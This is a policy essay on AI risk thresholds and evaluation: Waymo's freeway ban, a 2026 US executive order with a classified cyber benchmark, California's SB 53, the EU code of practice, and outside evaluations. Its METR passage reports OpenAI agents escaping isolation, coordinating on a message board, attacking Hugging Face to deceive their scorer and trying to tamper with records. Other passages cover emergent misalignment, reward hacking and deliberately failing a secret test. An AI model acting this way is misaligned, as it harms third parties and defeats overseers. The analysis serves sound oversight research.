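The ban was reasonable even without a written rule, because the first fix had failed, the people most at risk hadn't chosen to take part, and the DMV restricted only the roads where the problem occurred. The DMV could have gone much further. Cruise, another driverless car company, lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

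### RAND's argument against waiting

Keeping driverless cars off the road also leads to avoidable deaths if they are safer than the drivers they would replace. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra, who also co-wrote the 2016 report, and David Groves modeled this by comparing an early introduction of driverless cars with a later one.

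| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sold to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars start out much less safe, but they save more lives because they replace human drivers sooner and reach near-perfect safety by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a driverless vehicle company at the time, and states that he had no influence on the research.

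The result depends on cars improving as they drive more, and on the public continuing to accept them. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. She thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

Regulators also can't wait for driving data to show that cars are 10% safer before allowing them. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, almost 190 times as far as Waymo has driven, and the cars would need to be in wide use to cover that distance. RAND's article acknowledges that nobody has an accepted way to tell when cars reach a given level of safety. Kalra and Paddock propose starting with limited pilot programs and planning from the outset to revise the rules as evidence comes in.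 California's targeted restrictions make that approach easier, because the DMV can respond to a problem without shutting down the whole service.

On its website, Waymo cites RAND's research as a reason not to wait for perfect technology. That is a good argument against a 20-year national delay but a much weaker one against the freeway ban, because the company can still collect data on surface streets and test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban does more harm the longer it lasts. But Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles to publish that comparison, and its nationwide pause will delay it further.

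## Who sets the threshold in law: the classified US cyber test, California and the EU

California's DMV had the power to take Waymo's cars off freeways but no published rule for when to use it. The federal government's system for testing frontier AI models, by contrast, relies on a classified threshold, but the order that created the system doesn't let officials block a model that crosses it. California and the EU leave developers to write most of their own thresholds, but they regulate how developers apply them.

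### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until August 1 to do two things:

- Develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, makes this determination after consulting other officials.
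- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will also get it early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government sees a model first, then the partners, then the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of partners. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help novices make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

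The order expressly does not create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit requirement for releasing a model, and it sets no penalty for developers that don't participate. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without authority from an existing or new statute.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. Read literally, it gives the director the job of determining the threshold and "the Federal Government" the job of determining whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both jobs.

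The test determines which models the government asks to see early, but not whether they can be released. A developer could give the NSA its 30 days, learn that its model had set a record on the benchmark, and release it on schedule without breaching the order. Agencies also have to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, because the same skill at finding flaws that makes a high-scoring model dangerous also makes it useful to defenders for fixing them.

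The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Automated hacking tests can probably be done in 30 days, but a human trial like Active Site's, with eight weeks of laboratory work, could not.

### What the government did before the deadline

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit discussed below, states that the bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 at first returned only for trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on both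 models on June 30.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) apparently triggered the decision. The article calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because developers now know what can happen to a company that refuses.

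In its statement, OpenAI confirms that it changed its plans for the government, but not that it feared export controls. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products in 90 minutes has a strong reason to volunteer. The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

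The June cases also suggest that the official threshold may matter little. Officials have already restricted two companies' models without it, and could presumably restrict a model that scored below it.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said the framework was complete by the deadline. The statement didn't mention the benchmark, so it is unclear whether the threshold was ready too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials briefed a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

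The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The table separates those reports from what government documents confirm.

| Question | Confirmed by government documents | Reported by news outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework exist? | Yes, as a seven-page document dated July 31 | Officials finished it by the deadline |
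| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| How does a review work? | The government gets access for up to 30 days | Developers limit their own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it |
| Who reviews the model? | The order names the agencies that design the process | Officials from several parts of the administration |
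| Who are the trusted partners? | The government has told AI developers their names but withholds them from the public | Unknown, including whether any foreign government qualifies |

If the reported definition is accurate, whether a model is covered depends on officials' judgment as well as a test score. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models that are close to release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

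Surprisingly, the framework reportedly leaves out open models. Testing before release matters most when nobody can reverse the release, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the exclusion would exempt such releases. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the day after the briefing that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking. In August, an official reportedly defended keeping the framework private by saying the White House doesn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

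In September the government sent 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described this as a very partial disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement that month, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

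Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's answer of October 30. It withheld 30 records in full, 60 pages in total:

- the seven-page framework
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all of them emails, that tell AI developers which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release

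As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold them.

In this answer, the government claims that the framework falls under the national security exemption, which by law protects only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the document was classified later or part of it was classified all along.

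The emails to developers began on June 25, more than five weeks before the deadline for setting the threshold. Either the NSA finished early, or officials were treating at least one model as "covered" before they had defined the term. OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 the next day, but the government hasn't said which model was involved.

Protect Democracy could win its case without learning the threshold, because it has told the court that it isn't asking for the classified benchmark or the cut-off.

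### How much of a test needs to be secret

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and a framework that is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. His distinction is useful but could be finer, because the test questions, the cut-off and the procedure each raise different problems.

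There are strong reasons to keep the questions secret. A realistic hacking test might include unfixed flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would help attackers. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train to the test. With most benchmarks, the worry is that a company will train its model to score too high, but here a company might prefer a low score to avoid a month's delay. It could train its model to fail on the kinds of task it expects, and could do so much more precisely if it had seen the questions.

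Hiding the cut-off protects the test less than hiding the questions does. A company that knew the cut-off was 60% could stop training at 59%, but only if it could predict its score, which is difficult without the questions. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing the cut-off for an unknown test. The order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers, who have the most reason to game the test, may know more about it than the public does.

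Hiding the cut-off makes it harder for everyone else to contribute useful evidence. Suppose outside researchers can test whether a model breaks into simulated networks, and the model's true success rate is 30%. If the government's cut-off on a comparable test were 60%, about 25 attempts would probably be enough to show that the model is below it. If the cut-off were 33%, the researchers would need about 1,500 attempts. If it were 25%, the model would already exceed it. Without knowing the cut-off, the researchers can't choose how many attempts to run or tell whether any result would matter. They can only estimate the success rate as precisely as their budget allows and hope that an official finds it useful.

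Protect Democracy cites an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed analyses within about six weeks, but people now working on defenses can't know whether the government tests for this kind of failure.

A description in words would be much more useful than a bare percentage, since nobody can interpret a score on an unknown test. For example, OpenAI has published a description of its Critical level for cybersecurity, so readers can understand what it means that Astra has reached that level. If the NSA published a similar description, outside researchers could build their own tests of the same ability while the official questions stayed secret.

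The agency could also prove that it had fixed the cut-off in advance without making it public. Before each test, it would write the cut-off in a file with some random text and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. An inspector with a security clearance could later check the file against the code. This check wouldn't show that the cut-off was sensible.

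Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Secrecy about trusted partners also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other party's. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders currently have no way to check.

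### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, thinks the main weakness is that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. OpenAI found such a mistake in one of its biology tests for gpt-oss.

Liu would give the assessment to federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes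 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

This is a practical improvement because it would add a second technical opinion without revealing any questions. Liu concedes that it would take more time and resources, and time is scarce in a 30-day review. A bigger limitation is that the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them. The centers would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. They could probably catch a faulty test, but they would be in a weaker position to object that the threshold itself, which the public still would not see, was too high.

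### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

These compute figures only determine which companies the law covers, and the companies set the thresholds for danger themselves. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what precautions it applies. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain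 kinds of incident count, such as an AI system helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The developer must follow its framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

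Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published rules. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company required to publish such rules. The law doesn't let the state run its own tests, set a different threshold or stop a release.

The law makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, which those in Anthropic's first policies were not. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The attorney general could much more easily prove that a developer broke the promise "we will not release a model that scores above 50% without these filters" than the promise "we will consider all relevant evidence."

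### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

The code covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, developers normally define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Developers must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and assess it again, or restrict or withhold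 the model.

The code requires less public disclosure than SB 53. Developers give the full framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can object to the thresholds in it, but they publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also usually have to bring in independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

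The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start of the Commission's powers to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million.

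The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", a standard with no numerical threshold. This lets it act on dangers that no developer's tiers anticipated, but companies can't predict exactly when it will step in.

The American framework could also complicate the Commission's work. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, European officials might have to wait until the American review ends to get access to a covered model.

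### The three arrangements compared

| | US executive order | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold | The NSA director | The developer | The developer, under the code's requirements |
| Who measures the model | Government agencies | The developer | The developer, usually with independent evaluators; the Commission can also test |
| Who can see the threshold | Officials with clearance, and others if agencies choose to share it | Anyone, apart from redactions | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
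| What follows when a model crosses it | The developer is invited to give early access and help choose trusted partners | The developer must do what its framework promised | The developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or hold the model back |
| What the authority can do | Nothing under the order itself, though officials used export controls in June | Seek up to $1 million per violation | Require safeguards or a recall, and fine up to 3% of turnover |

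An advantage of the US arrangement is that the company selling the product doesn't set the threshold or grade the test. The NSA also probably knows more about offensive hacking than any AI regulator. In California and, to a lesser extent, the EU, the developer sets the threshold and grades its own tests, so much depends on how honestly it does so.

The arrangements also differ in what happens if someone moves the threshold shortly before a test, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research in July 2026. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might find out only after the release. Under the code, the developer must give the AI Office the new version within five business days, and the office can challenge it. If the NSA director moved the American threshold, the order would not require anyone to tell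 the public.

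## Research that starts from no particular decision

In much AI safety research, researchers notice something, test it, publish it and leave others to decide what to do. California's attorney general can penalize a developer that breaks its own rules, and the European Commission can order a recall, but neither has to act when a university group publishes an alarming result about a model.

### What happens to published findings

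For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for signs that anyone had acted on such results. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations.

| Group of findings | Number | Share |
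|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 | 86% of significant findings |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

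A finding counted as adverse if it came from testing an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a hazard that developers treat as credible in their own safety policies. A response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to describe the step publicly and credit the finding.

The last condition is strict. If a company quietly fixed a flaw the day after reading about it, that finding would still be among the 154. If companies had privately dealt with half of those findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The paper concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, not that companies ignore outside research. Companies can meet the condition on credit when they want to. For example, OpenAI published which of its reviewers' recommendations it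 had followed before releasing gpt-oss.

The low rate of binding action is also hard to interpret. Policymakers could do little for most of the period, so the low rate may not have the cause Wei would probably give, which is that researchers had failed to connect their results to something a policymaker could do. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in the last month of the count.

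The published figures don't separate studies designed around a decision from other studies, so they don't show which kind does better. Someone could sort the reports by whether they named a decision and a threshold in advance, but the comparison would be weak. If 36 of the 179 significant findings came from studies that did, and companies responded to 30% of those findings and 10% of the others, a standard test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With response rates of 22% and 12%, the chance would be closer to one in three. Finding a difference also wouldn't show that the design caused it, because a company that helps plan a study is probably more willing to act on the result.

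The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. A duty to reply publicly within a set time would help both kinds of research and produce the data missing from the count.

### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

By September 2026, many people in the industry wanted outside groups to verify companies' safety claims, including any promises to slow down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk (the danger that AI systems undermine human control or seize it entirely) has to mature before anyone can verify much.

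She argues that a verifier would need companies to make precise, standardized claims. Their current claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Evaluators would also need a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model's behavior matches what its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Even a good measurement might not stay valid for long, because AI could suddenly speed up its own development.

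Cotra therefore wants investigators to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She expects three benefits from publication:

- Companies could copy each other's safety practices. They rarely share details privately with competitors, and their public reports usually leave out too much to be useful.
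- Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but have much less to gain from fast progress.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an investigator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful inquiry from a friendly one.

This argument is stronger for loss of control than for the risks in the earlier cases. With biological weapons, experts broadly know what an attacker would have to do, so they can break the task into steps and test each one. With driverless cars, everyone agrees on what a crash is. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for losing control of an AI system, so a precise threshold written today could easily be based on the wrong measure.

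Cotra is open to thresholds. She eventually wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but she thinks the evidence has to come first. She also wants companies to keep slowing down on their own where safety requires it, even while the science is immature. But a company could use her argument to justify carrying on, because "we are still learning what to measure" can stay true for years.

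Researchers who start from no particular decision can also be biased. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic findings about what a new model can do, because the media, founders and social media users respond well to them. He would separate testing services from political advocacy and have government institutes and other groups with no stake in the testing industry choose what to commission. That would move evaluators closer to answering other people's questions, which is nearly the opposite of what Cotra recommends.

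### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Cotra's main example is her own work. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR staff members, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They had agreed on seven questions with the company beforehand. The table summarizes the answers from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

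| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale |
| What were their instructions? | To solve hacking puzzles using only a specified weakness in each target |
| What happened, and in what order? | The agents set up a message board on July 8, worked together on ways to cheat, and turned to Hugging Face in force on July 11 |
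| What was their reasoning? | They recognized that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% did so in small tests |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes. An estimated 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

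The inquiry corrected an explanation that people had already begun to rely on. On August 4, a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had produced the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

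The difference matters for safeguards. If the agents had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by protecting the answers better. Since they were trying to deceive the scorer, removing impossible tasks and isolating the agents properly would make more sense. A test designed beforehand around a release decision would probably have missed this, because its designers would have had to anticipate a message board.

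The investigators described their methods in enough detail for readers to see the weak points. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. Some estimates are also rough because they come from small samples. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that traced back to one coordinating agent, which is consistent with a true share from about 15% to 49%.

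#### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. METR says that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgments about wording and redactions.

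The developer's contract limits how openly evidence can be reported, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements at both extremes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for an earlier report and let it publish without their approval. Other terms include an exit clause that lets a developer prevent adverse findings from being published at all.

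The more serious restriction was on the questions the inquiry covered. In July, METR had proposed that investigators look for root causes after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that would include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably work. OpenAI's inquiry covered neither question, nor did it examine how effective the safeguards were or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The inquiry's methods were open-ended, but the scope OpenAI set left out the answers an executive would need for the main decision, whether to restart similar training.

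#### Who has used the report

OpenAI used the findings in its own report on the incident. The company had already slowed frontier model development by the time the two reports came out, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so the published findings can't have prompted that decision. The investigators had given OpenAI earlier drafts, but nobody has said publicly whether those influenced it.

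California sued OpenAI on November 16. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, the same figures as METR's. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". METR's report gives that argument some support, because several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May.

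OpenAI also relies on independent work in its defense. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who listed a "separate independent report" among the company's efforts to be transparent. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, published evidence was unusually valuable to the state because it could get little else.

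The investigators hadn't planned for a lawsuit, and a court may well find their evidence more useful than a test score. But their findings have this use only because another company was attacked and a prosecutor had the power to sue.

### From insecure code to a training method

Emergent misalignment is a better example of a discovery with no policy purpose. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were originally studying whether models can describe their own behavior. In February 2025, they reported that GPT-4o began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code after they trained it on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

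OpenAI took up the question within months. Its researchers linked the effect to patterns inside the model that resembled a "toxic persona" and found that a little further training on good examples largely reversed it.

In November 2025, Anthropic showed that something similar could arise without anyone choosing bad data. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during realistic training also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the cheating led to much less of this other bad behavior. Anthropic said it had begun using this method to train Claude.

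So in about nine months, a result that nobody had designed for a decision changed how a leading company trains its models. An approach like the Belfer Center's could easily miss this, because it involves looking for a fix to the model that researchers tested. Here, researchers found the problem in one company's model, and another company changed its training.

The discovery has been less useful for writing rules, because the experiments show that the effect can occur but not how often it occurs in ordinary products. A company that lets customers retrain its models could still base a rule on the discovery. It could ask each retrained model questions unrelated to the retraining and block the model if more than 1% of its answers were seriously harmful. If about 300 independent answers included no seriously harmful ones, the company could rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Someone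 would still have to choose the questions and justify the 1% threshold. But nobody would have known to propose this test before the accidental finding.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

If important discoveries come by accident, a government that acts only on strong evidence may be waiting for research that nobody has any reason to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence can make evidence harder to get. The paper was a response to people who wanted regulators to hold back, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom. When he vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, Newsom said that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence.

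They point out that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can hide the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the arithmetic used earlier for driverless cars, nine successes show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 28%.

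Casper and colleagues draw their historical examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues compare the doctor's and Singer's statements with a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress, which uses strikingly similar wording.

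The comparison shows that industries have abused calls for evidence, but not that such calls are wrong. By 1965 the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. For some AI risks, the evidence is thin. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that the analogy is also limited because some leaders of AI companies emphasize the dangers of their own products. It adds the cynical explanation that they may want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem.

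Ozone depletion is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Casper and colleagues use this history to argue that governments should act early, at least to find out more.

#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation covers how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures, and by their February 2025 count the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States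 one.

The invented example from earlier shows why this works. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and strict safeguards are worthwhile only above 15%. A regulator that agrees with those figures shouldn't require the safeguards. But the same uncertainty makes the good test worth $5.45 million, so the regulator should require the developer to run it if the whole exercise costs less than that.

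In this example, if the chance of danger were 2% or 50%, the test couldn't change the decision, so requiring it would waste money. Casper and colleagues accept that process rules can be burdensome, though generally much less so than substantive rules. They consider the burden practically negligible when a badly placed threshold makes a company register a model unnecessarily, because the only result is extra paperwork. But an eight-week laboratory trial costs $1.9 million, which is harder to dismiss.

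The opponents Casper and colleagues criticize may be closer to this position than the argument suggests. In one of the criticized articles, 17 scientists asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Newsom later signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 scientists had undisclosed industry ties. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't show that its proposal was wrong.

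#### What a decision rule says about missing evidence

Designing studies around decisions doesn't have to encourage delay, because a complete decision rule states what to do if the evidence is missing or unclear. The rule can require precautions before anyone has proved harm. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. The incinerator's planners treated the ash as hazardous until they had strong evidence that it wasn't.

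On this view, the tobacco industry benefited from the default, not from the demand for evidence itself. Companies could keep selling cigarettes while scientists argued, so every year of doubt was worth money to them. A rule with a deadline could reverse this incentive. If a regulator had required a warning label after 12 months unless the companies showed that it was unnecessary, the companies would have wanted the research to finish.

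The reply works only if somebody can set the default and keep it in place. An industry that would otherwise dispute the evidence will dispute the default instead, and can try to change it later. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it thought it might soon reach the next thresholds. A rule also has to name the hazard. A company can promise precautions in case a model might help make a biological weapon, but in June 2026 it would have had trouble doing the same in case its agents started a message board. Process rules and open-ended research are most valuable for hazards that nobody has listed yet.

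### Where the two approaches conflict, and where they help each other

Open-ended and decision-driven research compete most directly for money and access. A funder who ranks projects by value of information will tend to reject open-ended work, because nobody can estimate the value of a discovery they haven't imagined. Suppose each of 50 exploratory studies costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of revealing a problem whose early discovery would save $100 million. On average, each study saves $1 million more than it costs. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 finds anything, and even if a few do, almost all of the studies will look like failures. A funder who judged them by how many led to a decision would stop funding them too early.

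The figures in that example are guesses, and an enthusiast could pick guesses that justify any amount of exploratory research. It is probably more practical to set aside part of a budget for exploration than to make each study compete with a test that has a deadline. A developer with two weeks before a release has good reason to spend them on the test.

Penalties create another conflict, because investigators need staff to speak freely about an incident, while regulators need evidence of who broke a rule. OpenAI gave outsiders access, and less than three months after they published, it faced a lawsuit whose figures match theirs. Other companies may conclude that they should give nobody access. The state's complaint that OpenAI withheld information suggests the opposite lesson, but a company's lawyers will notice the first one. Casper and colleagues want the law to require documentation partly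 because lawyers already advise companies to avoid writing down dangers.

The approaches also need different standards of proof. Exploratory researchers can look at the data in many ways and report whatever stands out. This is a good way to find a hypothesis, but the pattern they find may be a coincidence. A decision, such as whether to adopt a regulation, should therefore usually wait for a second study with fresh data and a rule fixed in advance.

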